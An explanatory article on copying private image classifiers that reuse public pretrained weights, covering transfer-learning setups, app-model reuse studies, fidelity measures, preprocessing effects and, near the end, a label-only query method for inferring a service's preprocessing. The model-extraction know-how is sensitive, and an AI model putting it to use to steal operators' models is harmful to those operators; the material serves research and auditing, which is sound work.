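# Replicating private image classifiers from public pretrained weights

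## How private image classifiers are built from public parts

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as a list of bird species, types of skin lesion or traffic signs. Companies run classifiers behind websites and inside phone apps, and usually don't disclose how they work, but much of a classifier is often built from public parts. Training a network from scratch takes a large set of labelled images and a lot of computing, so developers commonly download a network that is already trained and either adapt it or use it unchanged. Anyone who works out which public network a private classifier uses, and how the service prepares images for it, can build a copy without repeating that training. The remaining work depends on how much the developer changed the network.

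### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Preprocessing decodes the file, resizes the picture to the fixed size the network takes as input, and rescales the values. A common size is 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 numbers.

The network passes these numbers through a long chain of layers. Most layers multiply their input by stored numbers called weights, add up the products and apply a simple function to the sums. Training sets the weights. A checkpoint is a saved file of trained weights.

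Nearly all of the network belongs to the backbone, which turns the picture into a list of numbers known as features. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that Microsoft researchers published in 2015, produces 2,048 features per image. No single feature need mean anything to a human reader, but pictures of similar things tend to yield similar lists. The last, small part of the network is the head, which turns features into one score per class. In its commonest form the head is a single layer, and the score of class i is

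zᵢ = wᵢ · f + bᵢ

where f is the list of features, wᵢ is a list of weights belonging to class i (one for each feature) and bᵢ is one further number. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They always add up to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities, so they preserve the differences between scores but not their overall level. The term "probability" is used loosely here, since a network can assign 0.99 to a wrong answer.

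From here on, the example is an imaginary service that sorts photographs of food into 101 dishes using a ResNet-50 backbone. Its head has 101 × 2,048 weights plus 101 added constants, or 206,949 numbers in all. The backbone has about 23.5 million, so less than one percent of the model deals specifically with dishes.

### What an outsider can see

The target is the deployed classifier, and the operator is the company that runs it. Customers of the food service have black-box access to the target, meaning they can send pictures and read the answers but cannot inspect the weights or the code. Operators differ in how much information they return. A service may return all 101 probabilities, the top five classes with their probabilities, or only the top-1 label, which is the name of the highest-ranking dish without its probability. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*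 (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a study of how to recognise the public network beneath a private one, describes another option, in which the operator perturbs the probabilities to protect privacy but keeps the top class the same.

A single label gives much less information than a full list of probabilities. One label out of 101 carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits, while the full list gives 100 independent numbers for every picture.

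### The public supply

Several libraries and websites offer free trained image networks. Torchvision, the image library of the programming framework PyTorch, distributes the ResNet family with weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models* (2025) describes torchvision as the official source of the ResNets that its experiments convert for phones. Another library, timm, provides hundreds of image architectures through one interface. Anyone can upload a model to the hosting site Hugging Face, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyses 1.86 million models from the site, including text and sound models as well as image models.

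The same architecture can have many checkpoints. Torchvision alone offers two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50, and other sites offer many more, so an outsider who knows only that the food service uses a ResNet-50 does not know any of its weights.

Operators reuse public weights mainly because their own data are scarce. Chen and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as one in which the private training set is far smaller than the set used to train the public network. Reuse also reduces accuracy little. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for running classifiers on encrypted data, cites earlier results in which small predictors on top of unchanged public features matched or came close to the accuracy of networks with every layer retrained.

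### Three ways to use a public checkpoint

According to *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for watermarking the models inside phone apps, an app developer can train a model from scratch, fine-tune a public one or use a public one directly. Fine-tuning can either change the backbone or leave it unchanged, so there are three cases of reuse, and what the operator has to hide differs greatly between them.

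The simplest private classifier is a public checkpoint deployed unchanged. For example, an operator might install a published ResNet-50 already trained on the same 101 dishes. Every weight is then public, including those in the head. The operator's secrets are the choice of checkpoint, the preprocessing, and any processing of the output, such as renaming the dishes or declining to answer when the top probability is low.

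A model can count as "unchanged" even if it has been repackaged. *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (2026) distinguishes adaptation, where a developer fits a model to a new task, from deployment, which includes converting the file to another format and quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits). Conversion alone can leave the weights intact. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) compares iPhone apps with their Android versions and finds that 62 of the 332 models common to both platforms had the same structure and parameters in different file formats. Quantization changes the weights slightly, which also changes the outputs.

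With a frozen backbone, the operator replaces the ImageNet checkpoint's 1,000-class head with a new one for 101 dishes and trains only the new head. The only private weights are the 206,949 numbers in that head. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, found this arrangement in a traffic-sign app built on MobileNetV1, a small Google network for phones. The *Gecko* paper gives the example of a chest X-ray service. Anyone can compute the public features of an X-ray, but only the operator has the trained head that uses them to diagnose pneumonia.

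An operator can also fine-tune the whole checkpoint, starting from the public weights and allowing training to change any of them. All 23.7 million numbers in the food classifier then become formally private, although their starting values are public and many may have changed only a little. Unlike a frozen backbone, a fine-tuned one contains some information about the operator's private photographs, so the design in *Gecko* forbids fine-tuning any part that outsiders can see.

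These last two cases are the ends of a continuous scale, which Huang and Chen describe with two numbers, N and F. The developer copies N − 1 layers of an N-layer public network, adds a new final layer, and leaves the first F layers unchanged during training. The whole backbone is frozen if F equals N − 1, and training updates every layer if F is zero. Among the apps Huang and Chen collected, the developer of a banknote-recognition app had retrained the top 28 layers of MobileNetV1 along with a new head, and the developer of a skin-cancer app had apparently retrained all of them.

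### How common reuse is

Most of the direct evidence comes from phone apps, because anyone can download and open an app's package, and the model is often inside. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. They identified 1,468 (about 3 percent) that run machine-learning models on the phone, and 602 of these left their models unencrypted. Only 22 percent of the encrypted models were unique, and a single model for checking that the camera is looking at a live person appeared in 81 apps. Much of this reuse may be ordinary licensing from commercial vendors such as SenseTime. The study does not establish how many of the models derive from free public weights.

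Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, made that comparison. From 62,822 Google Play apps they extracted 267 models in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones. They set aside 182 identical models that came straight from Google's Mobile Vision framework and compared the other 85 with the public models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's repository, using two scores:

- Structural similarity treats each model as a sequence of layers. It takes the longest subsequence that the two models have in common, doubles its length and divides by the total number of layers in both.
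- Parametric similarity applies to pairs that already match in structure. It lines up their layers and takes the longest unbroken run with identical parameters, as a share of all the layers compared.

Of the 85 models, 43 (51 percent) were more than 80 percent similar in structure to a public one. (The paper's introduction gives 61 percent, but its results and its table of models both give 43 models.) Only 6 of the 43 also shared more than 95 percent of their parameters with the public model, as they would if the backbone had been frozen and given a new head. In an example from the later *Smart App Attack*, a MobileNetV2 with 154 of its 156 layers frozen scores 98.72 percent for shared parameters.

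For that later study, Huang and Chen gathered 63,112 apps and found 1,345 TensorFlow Lite models in 394 of them. Of these models, 1,120 were unaltered Google Mobile Vision files, and 280 apps contained no other models. Of the remaining 114 apps, 53 had adapted a public model from TensorFlow Hub, a count that includes frozen backbones. The paper reports this share as 46 percent, which is correct for the 114 apps, but it is 13 percent of all 394 apps with models. Twenty-six of the 53 apps did image recognition.

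These matching methods are good at detecting frozen backbones, because a long run of identical trained weights does not occur by chance, but they are poor at detecting thorough fine-tuning. Once training has changed every layer, the parametric score drops almost to zero, which is also the score a model would get if its developer had borrowed only the published architecture and trained it from scratch. For example, the skin-cancer app's layers match MobileNetV1, but its descent from Google's weights is an inference. The Mobile Vision files show developers shipping other people's models unchanged on a large scale, but those models detect faces, barcodes and text, so they provide little evidence about classifiers like the food service.

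*Smart at what cost?* (2021) compares the models in apps layer by layer. Its snapshot of 16,653 Google Play apps, dated 4 April 2021, yielded 1,666 models, of which only 318 were distinct. With duplicates removed, 9 percent of the models shared at least a fifth of their weights with another model in the collection, and 4.2 percent differed from another in at most three layers. The study concludes that developers commonly retrain just the last layers of an available network. Nine percent is weak support for "commonly", but it is a low estimate, because the method relies on checksums, which change when a single weight changes, and because it misses any model derived from a public one if the collection has no other model from the same source. Only 7 of the 1,495 vision models were image classifiers, while 788 were object detectors.

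Newer collections of on-device models have been used to study how exposed the models are, not where their weights came from. The usable figures on origin therefore date from 2021 and 2022, when MobileNet was the usual choice and TensorFlow Hub offered 91 models to compare against. *THEMIS* (Huang and colleagues) reports 1,345 unencrypted models from 403 apps. *Smart App Attack* reported exactly the same number of models three years earlier, so the two papers probably describe the same crawl. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2025) obtained 89 models from 38,387 apps for use in an attack. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) lists, under weight theft, a 2024 study of about 210,000 Android apps. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 1,137 model files that Apple ships in its operating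 systems and examined their encryption, robustness and speed.

### Why phones are a poor guide to servers

When an app uses a cloud service, the model stays on the operator's server, so it can't be extracted from the app's package. The phone only collects the picture, sends a request and displays the result, as Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*. Sun and colleagues found signs of remote models in 1,341 apps, 266 of which used vision services. Nearly as many apps used remote models as ran models on the phone. The count of remote models covers only apps containing recognisable software from Google, Amazon or Baidu, so it can miss apps that send pictures to their maker's own server, whose packages may contain no trace of a model.

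The phone percentages are not a reliable guide to servers. App developers need small models, and most of those in the *THEMIS* collection were under 30 megabytes, while the weights of a ResNet-50 take about 100 megabytes at ordinary precision. A server can run far larger backbones, or several at once, and a company that can pay for such servers may also have the data to train its own network. But labelled images are expensive for cloud operators too, and far more free checkpoints are available now than at the time of the app studies. Chen and colleagues assume that models behind cloud services often descend from public ones, which is reasonable for their attack, but nobody has measured how often this happens. An outsider can only work out whether a particular service runs on public weights from the answers it returns.

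## What counts as a copy of a classifier

A rival who rebuilds the food service may only want an app that names dishes as reliably as the original, but a researcher studying the service's mistakes needs a model that makes the same ones, which is harder to build. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) separated these aims in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, and later research on model extraction (building a copy of a model from its answers to queries) still uses their distinctions.

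### Four standards

Let T(x) be the target's output for an input x, S(x) the output of the surrogate (the model built to imitate the target), and y the correct label. P is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated collection, that meet a condition.

- Equal task accuracy means that the surrogate is right at least as often as the target: P[S(x) = y] ≥ P[T(x) = y]. The two can be right about different images.
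- Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer, right or wrong: P[S(x) = T(x)].
- Functional equivalence means the same answer on every possible input, including inputs that no customer would send: S(x) = T(x) for all x.
- Identical weights means the same architecture with the same number in every position: θ(S) = θ(T), where θ is the full list of weights.

A functionally equivalent surrogate has 100 percent fidelity on any set of images, so it also has the target's accuracy. But a surrogate can match the target's accuracy with much lower fidelity.

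Whether two classifiers give the same answer depends on what the service returns. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive number leaves every top-1 label unchanged. This scaling does change the probabilities, so two heads that differ only in this way are equivalent for customers who see just the labels, but not for customers who see probabilities. For numerical outputs, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) uses a relaxed definition, under which the outputs must be within ε of each other on all but a share ξ of the inputs.

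Nobody can establish from outputs alone that two networks have identical weights. In many networks, each neuron passes on positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, and so does reordering the neurons within a layer. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that queries can at best narrow the target to a family of networks that behave identically. But an outsider who recognises the target as a public checkpoint can download its weights.

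Even identical weights don't guarantee identical labels. If the rival downloads the right ResNet-50 and has the right head, but shrinks photographs with a different resizing method, the network receives slightly different numbers and some labels may change. Jagielski and colleagues define x as the numbers that enter the network. For a working service, x has to be the uploaded file, so that the rival must also copy the preprocessing.

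Conversely, two classifiers can share most of their weights without one being a copy of the other. A competitor who puts an independently trained head on the same public ResNet-50 has more than 99 percent of its weights in common with the food service, but has copied nothing private. If that head sorts dogs into 101 breeds, the two services never give the same answer. The share of matching weights helps trace where a model came from, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone copied the operator's own work.

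### Why accuracy does not settle agreement

Suppose the food service labels 94 percent of 1,000 test photographs correctly and a surrogate labels 93 percent correctly. The service makes 60 mistakes and the surrogate makes 70. If no photograph fools both, exactly one of them is right on 130 photographs, and they agree on the other 870. If the surrogate instead repeats all 60 of the service's mistakes, with the same wrong dishes, and adds ten of its own, they agree on 990. Agreement therefore lies between 87 and 99 percent. With error rates e₁ and e₂ that add up to less than one, the general limits are

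1 − (e₁ + e₂) ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |e₁ − e₂|

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves an upper limit on how often two models can disagree.

A surrogate can also have high fidelity without reproducing any of the original's errors. One that labelled every photograph correctly would agree with the food service on 94 percent of them and share none of its mistakes. Anyone who wants to study the mistakes should measure agreement separately on the 60 photographs the service mislabelled.

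Models trained independently also agree on most images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same network ten times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random choices made during training. The models averaged 94.0 percent accuracy, and pairs of them agreed on 94.3 percent of the test images. When one model was wrong, another gave the same wrong answer about 46 percent of the time. On ImageNet, the models were 76 percent accurate, and pairs agreed on 84.8 percent of images and shared about 55 percent of their mistakes. So a surrogate with 94 percent fidelity to a 94 percent accurate target may be no closer to it than a second model the operator trained the same way.

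Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, offer a correction for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. They count how often two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and compare that with the figure for classifiers whose errors are unrelated. For the food service and its surrogate the expected figure is 0.94 × 0.93 + 0.06 × 0.07, or about 0.878. The corrected score is

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

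If the two classifiers are both right or both wrong on 95 percent of the photographs, κ is about 0.59. A κ of zero means no more overlap than chance. The score counts a match even when the classifiers name two different wrong dishes, so it measures whether they fail on the same photographs more than whether they give the same answers. Unequal accuracies also limit how high κ can go, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) stresses. Here it cannot exceed 0.92, even if the surrogate repeats every mistake the private classifier makes.

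A high κ is weak evidence of copying. Geirhos and colleagues took sixteen public networks of various designs, all trained on ImageNet, and tested them on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures with swapped textures. In all three experiments, the networks' errors coincided with each other more than human volunteers' errors did. Training on the same data with similar methods seems to be enough to make networks share mistakes.

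### How close a trained surrogate can get

Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely a trained surrogate can match its target under very favourable conditions. They trained a target on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, then trained surrogates on the target's answers, with full knowledge of how the target had been trained. Two random choices remained, the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They measured fidelity on three kinds of input, with both choices different from the target's and with both the same.

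| Inputs | Random choices differ | Random choices the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Pictures altered slightly to mislead the target | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random pixels | 60.2% | 65.7% |

The test accuracy was about 90 percent. A surrogate of this kind copies the target fairly well on pictures of clothes but poorly on other pictures. Even among ordinary pictures, the match was uneven. Of 90 trained models compared with the target, nearly all gave the same answer as the target on roughly the most typical half of the test set, and most disagreements were on unusual items.

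Surrogates with the same random choices did not match the target exactly because graphics processors don't always carry out the same arithmetic in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences grow as training proceeds. Bhojanapalli and colleagues isolated this effect on CIFAR-10 by fixing every random choice. Training on an ordinary processor gave identical weights each time. On a graphics processor, the weights diverged within 100 steps, and the finished models classified 3.7 percent of images differently.

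Jagielski and colleagues infer that, in their Fashion-MNIST experiment, even someone with the target's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4 percent fidelity. This limit is not general, since surrogates of a classifier for photographed house numbers reached 97.6 percent in the same paper. The limit also comes from training every layer from random initial weights, which a rival with a public backbone does not need to do. Another of their experiments hints at the difference this makes. They calculated all the weights of a small network directly from its outputs, but errors left fidelity at 80 percent. When they kept the calculated first-layer weights and trained the rest, fidelity rose to 99.75 percent. The network had only 128 hidden neurons, so the result is at most suggestive for a ResNet-50.

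Fidelity is limited when the target's own outputs are inconsistent. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) examines networks whose outputs for the same image vary at random. If such a target labels an image "ramen" 80 percent of the time and "pho" otherwise, no surrogate can be expected to match a single output more than 80 percent of the time. The study sends each image to the target 25 times, calculates the share of outputs that give the most common label, and averages these shares over the test set to estimate the highest fidelity any surrogate could achieve.

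### Can anyone reach functional equivalence?

Researchers have come close to exact copies of small networks by calculating the target's weights instead of training a surrogate. Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer that classify handwritten digits. For targets with up to 50,000 weights, the reconstructed network gave the same label as the target on all 10,000 test digits, and at 100,000 weights it differed on two. The method needs the target's raw scores at very high numerical precision, which few services would return.

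Ito and colleagues copied networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, using labels alone. Their copies agreed with the targets on over 98 percent of 100,000 random inputs. They define equivalence relative to a chosen distribution of inputs and allow a small share of disagreements, so it is the same as high fidelity on that distribution. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that some neurons almost never switch off, and that finding an input that switches one off becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. They proposed a way around this, but a ResNet-50 is far deeper and larger than any network in these demonstrations.

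Testing cannot prove functional equivalence for networks of realistic size. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks that output zero unless a few chosen pixels all fall within narrow ranges. With ten such pixels and 256 brightness levels, there are about 10²⁴ combinations to try. They also prove that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, so no known method is fast in every case.

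Huang and colleagues recommend in *SoK* that anyone claiming to have recovered a model's function test the copy on inputs sampled evenly from the whole input space, as well as on natural data. They support this with work on decision trees, where natural data can miss entire branches. The advice is less helpful for photographs, because nearly all evenly sampled images look like television static. Agreement on static would be evidence that the copy is not merely superficial, but it would not reveal the ten-pixel exception.

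### Which standard fits which purpose

Someone who wants the service without paying for it needs only accuracy, and fidelity can even be a drawback. The developer of a rival app has no reason to reproduce the food service's error of labeling pho as ramen. Jagielski and colleagues associate accuracy with theft and fidelity with reconnaissance, in which an attacker uses the surrogate to prepare another attack on the target.

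Studying errors offline requires fidelity on the kinds of image being examined, particularly those the target gets wrong. An audit requires more, because it may have to establish how the service treated a particular person or group. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, show why overall fidelity is not enough for this. Their target and surrogate chest X-ray classifiers were both ResNet-50s that started from ImageNet weights, and the two agreed on about 96 percent of images. The researchers then made thousands of variants of the surrogate by randomly switching off between 1 and 10 percent of its neurons. The variants' fidelity stayed near 96 percent, but the share of X-rays on which at least one variant contradicted the original surrogate ranged from 30 to 74 percent, depending on the extraction method and how many neurons were switched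 off.

Those percentages are less alarming than they sound, because each setting had 5,000 variants and an X-ray counted if even one of them disagreed. No single variant differed from the original surrogate on more than 4.4 percent of the X-rays. The variants also came from one surrogate, not from repeated attempts at copying. Still, an auditor has only one surrogate and can't tell which patients it classifies differently from the service. In the same study's experiments on US census data, estimates of how differently a model treats Black and white people also shifted between variants, more for predictions of income and employment than for predictions of whether someone had moved house. An auditor should therefore check a surrogate's agreement with the service within each group, and confirm important individual cases with the service itself.

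Meeting any of the four standards does not prove that a classifier was copied. Equal accuracy is not evidence of copying, and fidelity is evidence only to the extent that it exceeds what independently built models would reach. Identical weights are strong evidence of a common source, but both parties may have legitimately downloaded the same public checkpoint, so the useful comparison is between the parts that the operator trained.

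### What is wrong with copying experiments

Published results are hard to compare even when they use the same standard. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on training surrogates of image classifiers. Few stated clearly what the attacker was assumed to know, so the reviewers usually had to work it out from the experiments. No single measure of success appeared in all 47. Some papers reported the surrogate's accuracy but not the target's, so readers cannot judge how much of the target's performance the surrogate recovered.

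The reviewers sorted the 47 papers by what images the attacker had, what the target returned, and whether the surrogate used the target's architecture, which gave 24 combinations. They argue that comparisons are fair only within a combination, but the most popular one contains at most 11 papers, and six contain none. The targets were also easy. Forty-five papers used CIFAR-10 or one of two sets of small greyscale pictures, and none attacked a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. Most experiments used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, while a survey they cite found that some deployed models accept fewer than 100.

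For services built on public weights, the most serious omission is information about pretraining. Only 7 of the 47 papers say whether the target started from pretrained weights, and only 18 say whether the surrogate did. Of those 18, nine trained the surrogate from scratch, seven started from pretrained weights and two tried both. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that a pretrained surrogate can have a large advantage, especially if the target was pretrained on the same data. Some attacks described as "data-free" have a similar hidden advantage, because they generate their query images with a network someone else trained on real photographs. The reviewers want authors to declare all pretrained parts as attacker's knowledge, report both accuracy and fidelity, leave standard test sets intact, and measure what each component of an attack contributes. Huang and colleagues add that authors should plot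 fidelity against the number of queries, since a single final figure can't show how many queries a method saved.

An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues shows how much such a baseline can matter. Their target was an ImageNet classifier first trained on a billion Instagram pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on the target's answers to the ImageNet photographs reached 94.6 percent fidelity, on a looser measure that considers the top five classes. The same network trained on ImageNet's public labels, without querying the target, reached 93.9 percent. Nearly all the agreement came from learning the same task, and about 1.3 million queries added 0.7 points. An experiment on a fine-tuned public checkpoint similarly needs a control surrogate that starts from the same checkpoint and learns the task from other labels, without access to the target.

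## Why image preprocessing is part of the model

To match a service's answers to uploaded files, a rival has to copy its preprocessing as well as its network. The deployed classifier is two functions in sequence,

F(x) = f(t(x))

where x is the uploaded file, t is the preprocessing and f is the network. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, use this notation and count t as part of the target.

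Preprocessing discards most of a photograph. A 12-megapixel phone picture has 36 million numbers, and the network receives 150,528. Many different files therefore become the same network input and get the same label whatever the weights are.

### The chain from file to input

Decoding turns the file into pixels. A JPEG file stores each 8 × 8 block of the picture as amounts of 64 cosine patterns, which the decoder adds together. The formula is standard, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* that common libraries return slightly different pixels for the same file, partly because some use a faster, less exact calculation. Decoders also differ in whether they apply the orientation tag that phones add to pictures.

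Many hardware decoders produce colour as YUV (one brightness value and two colour values), while networks usually take red, green and blue. *SysNoise* (2023), a study of mismatches between training and deployment, gives the conversion formulas, which round to whole numbers, so pure red, (255, 0, 0), becomes (81, 90, 240) and converts back to (254, 0, 0). The compact format NV12 loses more because it keeps only one pair of colour values for every four pixels. Channel order can also differ between networks. The chip maker FuriosaAI's *resnet50 v1.5* takes blue first, while torchvision's version takes red first.

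Resizing an image requires computing pixel values at new positions. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest old pixel, bilinear takes a weighted average of four, and bicubic uses sixteen. Libraries implement even the simplest method differently. When Wang and colleagues used nearest-neighbour interpolation to shrink an artificial 6 × 6 pattern to 3 × 3, the Python library Pillow returned an all-black image and the OpenCV library returned an all-white one. Differences on real photographs are much smaller.

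Shrinking a photograph to a quarter of its width leaves one new pixel for every 16 old ones, and plain bilinear interpolation ignores 12 of the 16. Anti-aliasing avoids this by averaging over a wider area. According to *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026), Pillow and the anti-aliased modes of PyTorch and JAX widen the averaging window as the picture shrinks, while scikit-image blurs the picture beforehand. The word "bilinear" in a settings file therefore doesn't determine the resulting pixels alone.

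Most classifiers need a square input. A common recipe resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and cuts a 224-pixel square from the middle, which keeps 224/256, or 87.5 percent, of the shorter side. The crop covers only the central 672 × 672 pixels of a 1,024 × 768 photograph, or 57 percent of its area, so a garnish near the edge cannot affect the label.

Other services squeeze the whole picture into a square or pad it with blank borders (letterboxing). *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) compares the two methods on ultrasound images, using the same checkpoints. With squeezing, the average error was 49.45 mm and the model underestimated the circumference of every head. With letterboxing, the average error was 16.59 mm. This is an extreme case, since measuring a head depends more directly on shape than naming a dish does.

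The last steps change the scale of the numbers. Rescaling divides each value v by 255, and normalisation subtracts a mean m and divides by a standard deviation s:

v′ = (v/255 − m) / s

The usual ImageNet mean and standard deviation for red are m = 0.485 and s = 0.229, so a red value of 255, first scaled to 1, becomes (1 − 0.485)/0.229, or about 2.25, and 0 becomes about −2.12. Other checkpoints were trained on values between −1 and 1. If a rival feeds images on the second scale to a network trained on the first, they have less than half the contrast of the images the network was trained on.

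Numeric precision affects both the input and the network. Training normally uses 32-bit numbers, but a deployed system may use 16-bit numbers or 8-bit integers, which allow only 256 levels. According to PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the 8-bit versions of its two ResNet-50 checkpoints score 75.92 and 80.28 percent on ImageNet, against 76.13 and 80.86 for the originals.

### Published settings

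A rival who has a candidate checkpoint can usually look up its preprocessing. PyTorch's documentation warns that there is no standard recipe, that the right one can vary even between versions of the same weights, and that the wrong one may produce incorrect outputs. Torchvision therefore bundles a preprocessing function with each set of weights. PyTorch's *resnet50* page lists two sets of weights. The recipe for the older set resizes images to 256, and the recipe for the newer set resizes them to 232. Both use bilinear interpolation, crop to 224 and normalise with the same figures. The newer recipe keeps more of the photograph, 96.6 percent of the shorter side, so the two checkpoints receive different crops of the same image.

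The timm library stores the equivalent settings in a data configuration. For the example model in Hugging Face's *Quickstart* for timm, a MobileNetV3, the configuration specifies bicubic interpolation and a crop fraction of 0.875. But Hugging Face's *timm documentation* shows that the library's general function for building preprocessing defaults to bilinear interpolation. A developer who forgets to pass the configuration to it therefore deploys different preprocessing without seeing an error message.

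Models for Hugging Face's Transformers library come with a preprocessor_config.json file. According to the library's *Image processors* guide, this file holds the image size and the rescaling and normalisation settings. The library's *Image Processor* reference adds that some models have a second, faster processor built on torchvision. Two services can therefore read the same settings file and run different resizing code.

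Some published settings do little to identify a checkpoint. For example, the MobileNetV3 example and both torchvision ResNet-50s use the same mean and standard deviation, which remain in use by convention. PyTorch gives code that roughly reproduces how its developers calculated these figures, but the exact subset of ImageNet photographs they used is lost.

Operators have good reason to follow the published recipe, because a model can lose accuracy when its preprocessing changes. In one *SysNoise* experiment, a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow's bilinear resizing scored 76.6 percent when tested with the same resizing and 72.2 percent with Pillow's nearest-neighbour method. But an operator who trains a new head can choose other settings, and the head will partly adapt to them. An engineer who moves the model to a phone or a specialised chip may also have to replace the image library. The published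 recipe is therefore a sensible first guess, but the rival still has to test it.

### What a mismatch costs

*SysNoise* measures these effects on more than 20 networks. For the ImageNet tests, the researchers trained each classifier on images prepared with DALI, an NVIDIA library, then changed one part of the system at a time without retraining. They compared four decoders and eleven resizing methods, converted images to YUV and back, and lowered the numeric precision. They also changed "ceil mode", a rounding rule in some networks that affects the size of a layer's output. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, a vision transformer, lost from their starting accuracies of 76.39 and 84.63 percent, respectively.

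| Change | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, mean (worst) | 0.98 (0.98) | 0.61 (0.62) |
| Resizing, mean (worst) | 0.75 (1.69) | 0.43 (0.74) |
| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| 16-bit numbers | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 8-bit integers | 0.06 | 1.12 |
| Ceil mode | 1.24 | does not apply |
| All combined | 3.95 | 2.89 |

Preprocessing accounts for only part of the combined loss of 3.95 points, which includes the effects of 8-bit arithmetic and ceil mode. The separate losses also aren't additive. ResNet-50 lost 0.06 points when switching to 8-bit integers was the only change, but 1.09 points when the switch came on top of other changes. Small networks were generally more sensitive. MCUNet, designed for microcontrollers, lost 9.31 points with the worst resizing method.

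The decoder figure may mostly reflect the difference between DALI and the other decoders. Wang and colleagues had earlier tested a ResNet-50 with four decoders. Its accuracy was between 77.38 and 77.41 percent with Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg, and 78.14 percent with DALI. If the *SysNoise* networks behaved similarly, moving from DALI to any other decoder would lower accuracy by about the same amount, which fits the identical mean and worst losses in the table. A later *SysNoise* table does show FFmpeg about 1.1 points below Pillow and OpenCV, but the same numbers reappear in another table as results for a learned decoder, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

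### Why accuracy understates the change

A rival needs to know how many labels change. The drop in accuracy gives only the minimum, by the limits on agreement given earlier, because labels that become right offset labels that become wrong. If 30 of 1,000 food photographs lose their correct label, 20 gain it and 15 move from one wrong dish to another, accuracy falls by one percentage point while 65 labels change.

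In *SysNoise*, the combined changes raised the ResNet-50's error rate from 23.61 to 27.56 percent. By the same limits, between 3.95 and 51.17 percent of its labels could have changed. The true share is probably much nearer the bottom of that range because the pictures differ so little, but *SysNoise* doesn't report agreement, only accuracy.

A copy's accuracy can even improve when its preprocessing differs from the original's. In tests by Wang and colleagues, replacing Pillow's bilinear resizing with OpenCV's raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.4 to 78.0 percent. A rival judging by accuracy alone would prefer OpenCV, although at least 0.6 percent of the labels would differ from those of a service using Pillow. Likewise, a faithful surrogate of the food service has to use the service's settings, even if they don't suit the checkpoint.

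### Testing a guess with labels alone

Sitawarin and colleagues showed how to infer preprocessing from top-1 labels. Their method relies on preprocessing that can turn different images into the same network input. Cropping is the simplest case. If a service crops a 256-pixel square to its central 224-pixel square, the outer 16 pixels on each side can't affect the answer.

Some changes to an image also have no effect on the resized output. Apart from rounding, resizing is a linear operation, t(x) = Mx, where M is a table of averaging weights, so adding a pattern d to the image leaves the output unchanged if Md = 0. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) calculates such patterns exactly for widely used resizing code. When bicubic resizing halves an image, changing four neighbouring columns by 1, −3, 3 and −1 brightness levels leaves the output identical to the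 last bit, if the columns line up with the resizing grid. Multiples of the pattern also have no effect, so a person can plainly see a change that is absent from the network's input.

Sitawarin and colleagues begin with two images that the target labels differently. They repeatedly mix pixels from the two and query the target, keeping the labels different, until the images differ in only one pixel. They then narrow the gap in that pixel to one brightness level. This takes about 40 queries and yields an "unstable pair", u₀ and u₁, which lie on opposite sides of a class boundary.

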